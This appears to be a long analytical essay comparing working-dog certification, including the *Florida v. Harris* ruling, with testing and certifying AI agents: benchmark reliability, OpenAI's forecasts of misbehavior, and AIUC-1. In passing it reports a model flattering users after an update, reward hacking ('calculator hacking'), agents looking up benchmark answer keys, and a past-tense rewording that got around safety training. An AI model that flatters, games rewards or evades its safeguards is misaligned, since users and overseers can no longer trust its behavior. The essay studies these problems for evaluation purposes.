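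Even a good withdrawal rate is a poor measure of how often dogs misbehave. At Guide Dogs, a trained member of staff identifies a problem after talking with the owner, and several staff members then decide with the owner whether to withdraw the dog. If training can correct the problem, the dog stays in work. A dog that growled at a child and then responded to training would not appear among the 1,305. The people who keep the records work for the charity that bred and qualified the dogs, so they know the dogs well but have some interest in how a failure is classified.

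Reporting rules differ. The International Guide Dog Federation requires schools to record the date and reason when a dog leaves the program. In British Columbia, the handler has 30 days to tell the registrar that the dog has retired, died, become permanently disabled or stopped being able to do its job. The rules do not expressly require the handler to report that the dog snapped at a stranger, even though the registrar could cancel the certificate for it. A handler who depends on the dog also has a strong reason not to report it. Neither the act nor the regulation requires the registrar to publish how many teams have lost their certificates.

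### *Florida v. Harris*

US courts have disagreed over whether a certificate can be trusted without a record of failures. According to the US Supreme Court's 2013 opinion, a Florida officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck in 2006 and led his drug detection dog, Aldo, around it. Aldo alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the five drugs Aldo could detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine, including 200 pseudoephedrine pills and 8,000 matches. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo alerted at the same door, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

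Harris's lawyer argued that Aldo's alert had not given Wheetley probable cause, the legal ground he needed for the search. Aldo's one-year certificate from a private company had expired the year before the first stop, and he had earned it before he and Wheetley became a team. Either fact would have made it invalid under the American Working Dog Association's terms. The pair had since taken a 40-hour refresher course and trained for four hours a week, including in some vehicles and buildings that contained no drugs. The training logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs and performed "satisfactorily," the higher of two grades. Wheetley recorded Aldo's alerts on the road only when they led to an arrest.

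The Florida Supreme Court ruled for Harris in 2011. It required the state to produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of what they meant, evidence of the handler's experience, and field records that included alerts where no drugs were found. The court reasoned that field records could help show whether a handler was cueing the dog or the dog was responding to smells left by drugs no longer present. Under the ruling, an officer who did not keep field records could never have probable cause based on the dog's alert.

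The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that courts should judge probable cause by all the circumstances, not by a fixed checklist. A new dog, for example, would have no field record. If a genuine organization has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that the dog's alert justifies a search unless other evidence casts doubt on this. Recent, successful training can support the same presumption without a certificate. The court added that police also want accurate dogs, because false alerts waste time and expose officers to unnecessary risk.

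Under the ruling, a defendant can still contest a certificate by arguing that the certifying body's standards are too lax, that the handler cued the dog, or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. The defendant can also ask about the team's record in the field. Harris first questioned Aldo's training, including whether it used enough blind tests, at the Supreme Court, which was too late. The Florida court then withdrew its earlier opinion, according to Justia's *Harris v. State*.

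### Why errors in the field are hard to count

Kagan mainly argued that field records can mislead in both directions. If a dog fails to alert to a car containing drugs, the officer lets the driver go and nobody learns of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, since the drugs may have been too well hidden or may have left a smell behind. Wheetley thought Harris had transferred the odor of methamphetamine to his door handle. In a controlled test, the examiner knows where the drugs are and can score every response.

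A controlled test measures a dog's ability to recognize a scent better than roadside records do, but the test result alone is not enough to judge whether a particular car should be searched. Suppose a dog alerts to 95% of cars that contain drugs and 10% of those that do not. If half the cars in the test contain drugs, about 90% of its alerts are correct. If only 5% of the cars it checks on the road contain drugs, the figure drops to 33%, even though the dog's ability has not changed. Unlike a certificate, a complete record of roadside alerts would show this drop. A one-in-three chance might still be enough for probable cause, which has no fixed percentage, but a judge should know whether the figure is closer to 33% or 90%.

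Whether an alert to lingering odor counts as correct also depends on the purpose of the record. If someone smoked marijuana in a car that morning, a trainer can fairly score an alert as correct even though the car contains no drugs, but the driver has still undergone a search that found nothing. Suppose a dog alerts 100 times, officers find drugs 40 times, and an old smell was present in 20 other cases. The dog was right about the odor 60 times, though only 40 searches found drugs. The Florida court treated alerts like those 20 as errors and the US Supreme Court did not, but a record that listed them separately would have served both courts.

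Wheetley's log could not support either calculation. Thirty arrests might follow from 35 alerts or from 300, a success rate of 86% or 10%. The training logs showed that Aldo found drugs when they were present, but the opinion gives no count of his alerts in places without drugs.

The court's point about police incentives is weaker than its point about measurement. An officer who already suspects a driver benefits from any alert, because it permits a search that might turn up a weapon or, as in Harris's case, something the dog was never trained to find. Much of the harm from a false alert falls on the driver. Handlers' expectations can also affect where dogs alert. Outside checks are therefore still needed, even if police forces want good dogs.

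AI systems avoid part of this problem, because ordinary software can log every request and every action. The company that manages apartments could easily count how many repairs its agent ordered last month and how many of those were unnecessary. Mistakes of omission are harder to see. If the agent reads an email about a smell of gas and wrongly decides that no repair is needed, there is no order to review. But the company, unlike the police, can check a random sample of the cases in which the system took no action. If employees reread 300 of these emails and find three that needed a repair, the company can estimate that about 1% of the emails the agent took no action on needed one.

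### When the record is missing or private

An empty failure record can mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it. Suppose an issuer has certified 500 teams and heard of no serious incident in a year. If handlers report every incident, the issuer can be about 95% confident that the yearly rate is below 0.6%. If they report only one incident in ten, the same empty record is compatible with a rate of 6%, or 30 incidents a year. If the issuer doesn't know what share of incidents it hears about, the record sets no useful limit on the rate. A small audit could help more than waiting another year. The issuer could phone 50 handlers and the people they live with, ask about specific events such as growling or refusing to cross a road, and compare the answers with its files.

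A private record is better than none, because the school can use it to improve its tests and decide which teams to visit. The American Working Dog Association keeps every score sheet, including those of teams that fail, and does not give the handler a copy. The sheets can serve as evidence in a legal dispute, but a handler who wants to know how narrowly the dog passed has to rely on the evaluators' debriefing. People outside the organization cannot tell whether 2% or 20% of a certificate's holders later lose it, so a stricter school gets no credit.

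*Florida v. Harris* may have made this worse for detection dogs, because officers can rely on a certificate and training logs without keeping field records, and complete field records give the defense material for cross-examination. The Florida court's rule would have reversed that incentive, but it would also have excluded good dogs whose handlers had poor paperwork. A certifying body could achieve much of the same result by requiring a complete log of alerts for renewal. A dog in its first year would need no log, which answers Kagan's objection about new dogs.

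A public register of guide dog incidents with names attached would reveal that particular people are blind and might lead them to hide a dog's mistakes for fear of losing it. A school could instead publish yearly totals of teams at work, years worked, and withdrawals and serious incidents by type. Caron-Lormier and colleagues' figures come close to this for withdrawals and identify no handler. People who rely on the certificate could use such totals to compare schools if all the schools defined a serious incident the same way.

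## How reliable and valid behavioral tests of AI systems are

A system builds up a failure record only after it starts work, so its first certificate has to be based on tests. An examiner can retest a dog only on a later day, when it is a little older and may remember the first test. With an AI system, the examiner can resend exactly the same input, reword the task, or repeat the test after the provider updates the product. A system's results may hold steady in one of these retests and change a lot in another.

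### The same input again

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on 15 models on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Each agent attempted every task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code. τ-bench imitates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated passenger, uses tools to look up or change bookings, and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, but results still varied between attempts. Servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change one word of an answer and then everything after it.

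Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers models released up to May 2026, calculates an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score only 0.04. Agents' averages over all tasks ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Five failures in five attempts also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. The weakest agent completed 17% of the tasks and another completed 79%, but their consistency scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.81.

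The team replaced its older scores with these after several readers pointed out that the first formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. *New Paper*, the group's summary for general readers, still gives the older range of 30% to 75%, which makes the agents look less consistent than they were.

A buyer may care more about whether an agent succeeds every time than about its average success rate. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. At the time, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

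Current agents do much better. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the airline tasks with a consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. These figures imply a pass^2 of about 74%. If the agent had the same 79.5% chance on every task, its pass^2 would be 63%, so its failures tend to recur on the same tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since built harder versions. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports single-attempt scores of about 85% for the leading text agents and 67% for the best voice agent. Sierra also reported about 63 percentage points of room for improvement on a banking test that requires company knowledge, which implies a best score of about 37%.

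A certificate can account more easily for failures that recur on the same tasks than for random ones. Suppose two repair agents each handle 90% of tenants' emails correctly. One always fails on emails with photographs, which are a tenth of the emails, and the other fails at random. Their pass^8 scores, which measure the chance of handling the same email correctly in all eight trials, are 90% and 43%. An issuer could certify the first agent for emails without photographs, but excluding a type of email wouldn't make the second agent more reliable.

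An agent can reach the same result through different steps. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents mostly chose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. An agent that books a plumber and then checks the tenant's address may make the same booking as one that checks first, but only the second has followed a rule to check before booking. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to do a task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability.

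Questionnaire scores can be far more repeatable. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, the score was identical all 50 times. But when the researchers added nine neutral exchanges to the conversation, the scores of four out of five models gradually rose. An examiner who starts a new conversation for every trial would miss this drift, so a system that will hold long conversations also needs long tests.

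*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) was less favorable, finding that models' personality scores varied more than people's across repeated measurements. Models may answer more consistently when playing a detailed patient role than when answering general questions about personality. Whether or not this explains the difference, an issuer can't apply one test's repeatability figure to another test.

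### The same task in different words

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave 25 open-source models two personality questionnaires with 71 statements in total. The models rated how well each statement described them on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the order of the statements 250 times and wrote 100 rewordings of each one, collecting more than two million responses.

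Shuffling the statements alone could shift the scores considerably, because they were all presented in a single conversation and each answer became part of the input for the next. Larger models' scores varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Having models reason in writing before they answered usually increased the variation. Rewriting the statements to suit an AI system, such as replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects," did not make the scores more stable.

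A standard deviation of 0.3 points is modest for a single answer, though Tosato and colleagues doubt that current models can behave consistently enough for critical uses. A model that chose 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time would have that standard deviation. Whether this much variation matters depends on how much the models differ from one another. If their true scores also had a standard deviation of 0.3, half of the variation in single results would be noise, and a ranking based on one run would be unreliable. The questionnaires also measure how models describe themselves, which may not match how they behave.

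Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents on actual work, using GPT-4o to rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Across the two benchmarks, agents succeeded 4% to 24% less often on these versions than on the originals. Most agents handled broken tools and renamed data fields better than the rewritten requests.

The results depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.5 had a ratio of 1.00 on the airline tasks, where even a badly worded request leads to one of a few possible actions. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on whatever it finds.

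An agent's results can also change even when the ratio is 1.00. An agent that fails three tasks it used to complete, and completes three it used to fail, keeps the same success rate. An issuer should therefore compare the results task by task.

Average test results across ordinary rewordings of a prompt reveal little about deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one wording that works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

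### The same product after an update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, people using "GPT-4o" had dealt with the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again.

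The update looked good in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly" off, but the release process included no test for flattery, and the company went ahead. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement.

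A certificate issued for "GPT-4o" would have remained valid throughout because the name did not change. A rule that required providers to report only major changes might not have triggered a retest, because OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle. Even an immediate retest would have helped only if it covered flattery. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, about one every ten weeks.

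OpenAI's account doesn't say how often the model flattered people before and after. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. An issuer who applied the old rates to the new version would have been substantially wrong about those 11.

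Rates also changed while the version stayed the same. For many kinds of misbehavior, they varied more during one version's period of use than they changed from that version to the next. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt during these periods, or from changes in what users asked for. Keeping the same model version is therefore not enough to keep behavior the same. The issuer would also need to keep the system prompt unchanged and regularly check that users' requests still resemble those in the test.

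### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

A perfectly repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness."

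The review gives an example of how a reasonable-looking test can mislead. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on it may still make mistakes with the larger numbers common in ordinary business. The review's percentages are also somewhat uncertain. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.52. That is lower than the 0.61 that raters need to pass the guide dog checklist exam, though the review used a slightly different version of kappa.

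Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests with each other. Two benchmarks that measure honesty should rank systems in much the same order (convergent validity), and neither should agree as closely with a benchmark for something else, such as mathematical skill (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats both kinds of validity as the core of construct validity for AI. If a supposed honesty test ranks systems almost exactly as a mathematics test does, it is probably measuring general ability.

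*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that they had construct validity for concrete harms but largely lacked it for harms that depend on values or context. The scores also depended on how the researchers ran the tests, so they don't describe the model alone. Guide dog raters have a similar problem with vague items such as "lacks initiative."

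Flaws in a test can also distort its results. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. In GAIA, the Princeton team found three ways for an agent to reach the answers or learn which benchmark it was taking. Some agents went straight to websites that listed the answers, so those successes were evidence that they could find answer keys rather than evidence of a skill an employer needs.

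A good benchmark may still be a poor test of a particular configured system. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark's tasks, tools, permissions and simulated users may differ from the product's, so someone has to show that the results carry over. For example, an airline test that lets an agent change bookings freely provides little evidence about how a repair agent with a $400 spending limit will behave.

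### What models report about themselves

Personality questionnaires are an easy way to test an AI system, but they record only its answers. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers with their behavior in five tasks adapted from psychology. To test sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer. The other tasks measured risk-taking, social bias and two aspects of honesty.

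Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that studies of people would suggest, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its agreeableness score but hardly affected how often it gave in to the user. The largest models did somewhat better. For one of them, Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model, 82% of the links ran in the direction suggested by studies of people, which was clearly better than chance.

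The study is strong evidence against reading a model's personality score as one would read a person's, but weaker evidence that the scores are useless. About 24% of the links between traits and behavior were significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance if the two were unrelated, and a link that runs opposite to the human pattern could still help predict behavior. Han and colleagues also analyzed each model separately, in effect testing whether it gave in more often under the settings in which it rated itself as more agreeable. An issuer comparing two systems would instead want to know whether the one with the higher score gives in more often.

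*Stable Personas* (2026) found a similar gap between models' self-ratings and their behavior in long conversations. Researchers had models play characters with strong, moderate or weak traits. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, the self-ratings of models playing characters with strong traits rose by an average of 0.2 points, while observers' ratings of them fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the researchers had described the character.

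In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked models' responses to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the responses fully met none of them. The C-BARQ questionnaire for dogs avoids this difficulty because someone who has lived with the dog fills it in, describing what the dog did. The AI equivalent would be a questionnaire for staff who work with the system every day.

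A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether it has made a mistake. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. When they compared a success with a failure, the agent had reported higher confidence in the success between 54% and 75% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 50% for guessing. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but a supervisor can't use that rate to decide which cases to check. A certificate should not depend on an agent passing its doubtful cases to a person unless the issuer has tested how well the agent identifies them.

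### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, appear to have published the only direct test of whether pre-release results predict how often a model misbehaves in use. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the same grader assessed the new model's real conversations. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026.

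The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the release. It analyzed the earlier releases in retrospect. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts resemble a temperament test in which examiners deliberately provoke a dog. On the kinds of misbehavior that both methods covered, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts 54%, which is close to chance.

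The forecast rates also correlated closely with the real ones (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But a forecast that repeated the previous version's rates would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. On the team's main measure of accuracy for GPT-5.4, the method was not better overall than this simple forecast. It did better mainly where rates had changed, beating the old rate in 8 of 11 such cases. These cases matter most in deciding whether an update needs a new certificate.

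The largest error was in forecasting "calculator hacking," a kind of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been that the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. The researchers estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold in a perfectly realistic environment. Examiners of agents that rely heavily on tools should therefore put much of their effort into making the simulated tools realistic.

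The study has other limits as a model for certification. It excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts apply to one consumer product, not to a system that a company has configured for one job. The same model graded the replies before and after release, so misbehavior it missed both times would not count as a forecasting error. Outsiders usually can't obtain a company's conversations, but forecasts based on a public collection of chats were less accurate yet still informative.

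Hsu and Arnesen also compared behavior in tests and in real use, but they measured the gap between the two rather than checking a forecast. Companies may have more evidence internally. The developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) said that companies base important safety decisions on attacks they run internally, user logs and user feedback rather than on published benchmarks. Someone who has to rely on a certificate can't check that evidence.

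The published record on dogs is much longer, but most guide dog studies rely on the school's own decision to pass a dog. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with what the model did in real conversations, as judged by a fixed grader, and no one had removed the worst performers first. A few more studies like this one, conducted by outsiders on configured systems, would be more useful for certification than many more benchmarks.

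### What cheap repetition can and cannot do

Examiners can use a fresh copy of an AI system for each trial, which avoids the fatigue and learning that limit repeated tests of an animal. They can also run the copies at the same time, so thousands of trials may take an afternoon. Later versions of the system may still learn the test questions if the developer trains them on text that includes published ones. A certificate issuer would therefore have to keep some of its tests secret and replace them regularly.

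*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three things a safety test needs before it can support a claim about real use: enough trials to detect a difference that matters, inputs that represent real use, and evidence that good results extend beyond the items in the test. Repeating the test adds trials but doesn't meet the other two requirements.

The limits of repetition are easy to calculate. Suppose that a system succeeds 80% of the time on average, but its success rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an examiner makes *N* attempts spread evenly over *m* randomly chosen wordings, the typical error in the estimated average is

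√(*w*² / *m* + *s*² / *N*)

where *w* is the standard deviation between wordings (0.10) and *s* is the standard deviation of single attempts with the same wording (about 0.39). With 1,000 attempts at one wording, the typical error is about 10 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Another 9,000 attempts at that wording would hardly reduce it. With ten attempts at each of 100 wordings, the examiner still makes 1,000 attempts, but the error falls to about 1.6 points. The same reasoning applies to different customers, documents and tools. Even then, the estimate holds only for the kinds of wording that the examiner thought to include.

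The same nervous system and hormones shape a dog's reactions to traffic, thunder and strangers, so an examiner who has seen one reaction has some reason to predict the others. An examiner has no comparable biological reason to think that an AI system that admits its mistakes in a customer chat will also do so in a spreadsheet, and repeating the chat test cannot supply one.

An AI system's behavior may still be consistent across situations for other reasons. Tosato and colleagues describe research in which further training models to write insecure code made them behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and help predict changes in behavior. So something inside a model can link its behavior across different situations, but these links come from training, and nobody knows in advance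 which ones a new version will have. Until an issuer has tested for them, it has better grounds for certifying that a system asks for approval before spending more than $400 than for certifying that it is "cautious."

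## Existing ways of approving one AI system for one use

At least one commercial scheme, AIUC-1 from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), already certifies AI agents for things as specific as staying within a spending limit. It is the closest thing AI has to a working-animal certificate. Most other schemes examine a line of products, a company's procedures or a developer's safeguards.

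### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC emerged in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025), and launched AIUC-1 the same year. The scheme is private and voluntary. Vendors want the certificate mainly because large customers ask how vendors control the risks of their agents. The accounting firm KPMG obtained one for its agentic system. KPMG says other holders include Fin, whose agent answers customer service questions, Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and the programming tools Cursor and Lovable.

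The standard has more than 50 controls, which are safeguards or procedures that a vendor needs to have in place. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from one of the certified companies, describes six areas:

| Area | Examples of what assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal data, or of one customer's data to another |
| Security | Resistance to prompt injection and other attacks |
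| Safety | Harmful or off-topic answers, and human review of risky ones |
| Reliability | Invented facts, and tool use beyond the agent's job |
| Accountability | Named owners, logs and plans for handling incidents |
| Society | Safeguards against helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

None of these areas covers how well an agent does its job. Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for accounting firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certificate shows they "operate safely" in audit work. An accountant would also want to know how often an agent overlooks a false invoice, which tests for invented facts or unsafe tool use do not measure. In this respect AIUC-1 resembles the Public Access Test for assistance dogs, which checks that a dog behaves well in a shop but not that it can do its tasks.

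An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited. After the vendor chooses which agent to submit, AIUC's staff look for gaps in its policies and safeguards and help fill them. AIUC then attacks the agent with planted instructions and tries to make it invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Finally, AIUC reviews the file and issues the certificate.

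The auditor mostly examines the organization around the agent. BSI, another of the auditors, describes its work in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC does the part that most resembles a temperament test, provoking the agent and watching what it does. An auditor can confirm that a vendor has a rule against paying unknown suppliers, but the evidence that the agent follows the rule under attack comes largely from AIUC, which also issues the certificate.

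The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months, according to Fin. This requirement sets no limit on failures, so it is less clear what happens after a bad result than after a missed test. A buyer would learn more from a published limit, such as one leak of personal data in 1,000 attempts.

Testing every three months is far more frequent than the retests for guide dogs, but AI products change faster. If a provider updates a model at a random point between two tests 13 weeks apart, the agent runs on the new version for an average of six and a half weeks before anyone retests it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in the period before the model's flattery problem. An agent built on a product updated that often would have changed at least once by nearly every test. A fixed timetable helps catch gradual changes, but a known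 update should prompt its own test.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so certificates issued in January and October may be based on different requirements. Frequent revision lets AIUC cover new kinds of attack quickly, but it makes certificates harder to compare, and buyers need to check which version an assessor used.

### The vendor's choice of agent

AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent," as cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to submit, and which tools, data and setting the assessment will cover. Zeltser warns that a description as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate does not cover what the buyer will use.

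Sigman advises companies with several agents to begin with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst possible consequences. A vendor that mainly wants a badge has a reason to do the opposite. A company that sells one agent to look up delivery dates and another to change customers' bank details could certify only the delivery agent, put the badge at the bottom of its website and let buyers assume that it covers both. Fin tells buyers to ask for the report behind the badge, because the certificate typically covers particular products. But *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, describes the certificate as a sign that an organization takes AI governance seriously, which encourages buyers to think it applies to the whole company.

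In its July 2026 reply to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed defining an agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can, with some autonomy, choose and carry out actions. This definition would help a little, but both agents in the example would meet it, so the vendor could still submit the easier one. A public register that listed each certified agent's model version, tools and permissions would show that the other agent had been left out.

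A vendor's honest description of its agent may not match the agent in use, because customers often set up the product themselves. Suppose the vendor certified the apartment company's repair agent with a limit of $400 per order, and the company then raised the limit to $4,000 and connected the agent to a new payment system. The certificate would now be weak evidence about the agent ordering the repairs. AIUC accepts the general point, and told the Financial Stability Board that a bank remains accountable for its own configuration whatever certificates the provider holds.

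An AIUC-1 certificate therefore comes close to individual certification when a firm certifies an agent that it built and runs itself, and does not alter it. The certificate is closer to type approval when a vendor certifies a product that thousands of customers will configure. In that case, each customer still has to check its own version.

### An issuer that sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser sees the closest precedent in the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

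AIUC adds to the problem by helping to fill gaps and later testing the safeguards it advised on. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. Desai, who runs Schellman, was discussing developers of advanced AI, but the principle applies equally to AIUC, Schellman's partner. Guide dog schools have the same difficulty when they certify dogs they trained.

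AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC itself would bear losses on the agents it certifies. This does distinguish AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not have to repay investors when highly rated bonds failed. How much it restrains AIUC depends on how the expected losses compare with what AIUC earns from certification. Suppose AIUC earns $60,000 from certifying a doubtful agent, and the agent has a 2% chance of causing a loss that uses up its whole policy. With a $1 million policy, the expected cost is $20,000, so AIUC would still gain by issuing the certificate. With a $10 million policy, the expected cost is $200,000, and AIUC would do better to refuse. If the vendor buys no insurance, or AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers, the incentive to be strict nearly disappears.

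An insurer can also profit from unsafe customers, as long as they pay for their risk. According to Reinsurance News, AIUC has said that the cost and availability of its cover depend on audit results, with better terms for safer systems. A vendor with a risky agent might pay twice the premium and remain a profitable customer. The people who deal with the agent see only a certificate, which looks the same at either price. Publishing the premium per million dollars of cover would help them judge the risk, though vendors would probably object.

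Insurers do not yet have the experience to set accurate prices. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers profit from measuring risk correctly and so have reason to fund research, set standards and audit their customers. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout was a consultant to it. All three concede that insurers lack good risk models for the most advanced AI and cannot reward good behavior effectively without them. If an insurer covered 50 agents for a year and received no claims, the true yearly claim rate could still be as high as about 6%. On a $1 million policy, the expected yearly loss could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about $60,000.

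The historical cases in the same article are encouraging but not very similar. American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study electrical fires and certify products, and in 1959 they set up an institute that later rated cars for crash safety. Trout and colleagues credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century, though it existed for only the last four decades. The institute belonged to the insurers as a group, so no single company's sales depended on a good rating for a particular car. Car insurers could also learn from a great many crashes every year.

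Vendors also choose their own auditors. Zeltser notes that auditing firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" assessments have already threatened the credibility of an older type of security report. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned about this race to the bottom. AIUC is responsible for removing lax auditors, but it also needs auditors to issue more certificates. The number of auditors is growing. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November.

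The international standard ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages AI, separates these roles better. Outside accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies against it, and BSI holds three such approvals. Without giving up insurance, AIUC could ask one of these bodies to take over accrediting its auditors, and it could assign auditors to vendors at random so that a lenient firm would not attract more work.

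### Pairing the certificate with a SOC 2 report

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report in which a licensed accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems.

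The combination makes sense because each assessment can find problems that the other misses. An agent might resist every planted instruction while a former employee's password still opens the database it uses. A SOC 2 examination should find that password, but a test of the agent probably would not. A company that manages its passwords perfectly may still have an agent that obeys a command hidden in an email, and Zeltser notes that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents.

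As Desai points out, the accountants also bring rules about competence, independence and quality review that their profession has developed over decades. But promises of fast and easy audits have threatened SOC 2, the older type of report, so a vendor's freedom to choose a lenient auditor remains a problem. AIUC also keeps its several roles under the partnership and still has an interest in the sale of insurance.

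SOC 2 itself may soon change. By the end of October, the AICPA was seeking public comment on revisions to the criteria accountants use for these reports (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A buyer comparing two vendors' combined reports may therefore have to account for different versions of both standards.

### The case for approving models or companies

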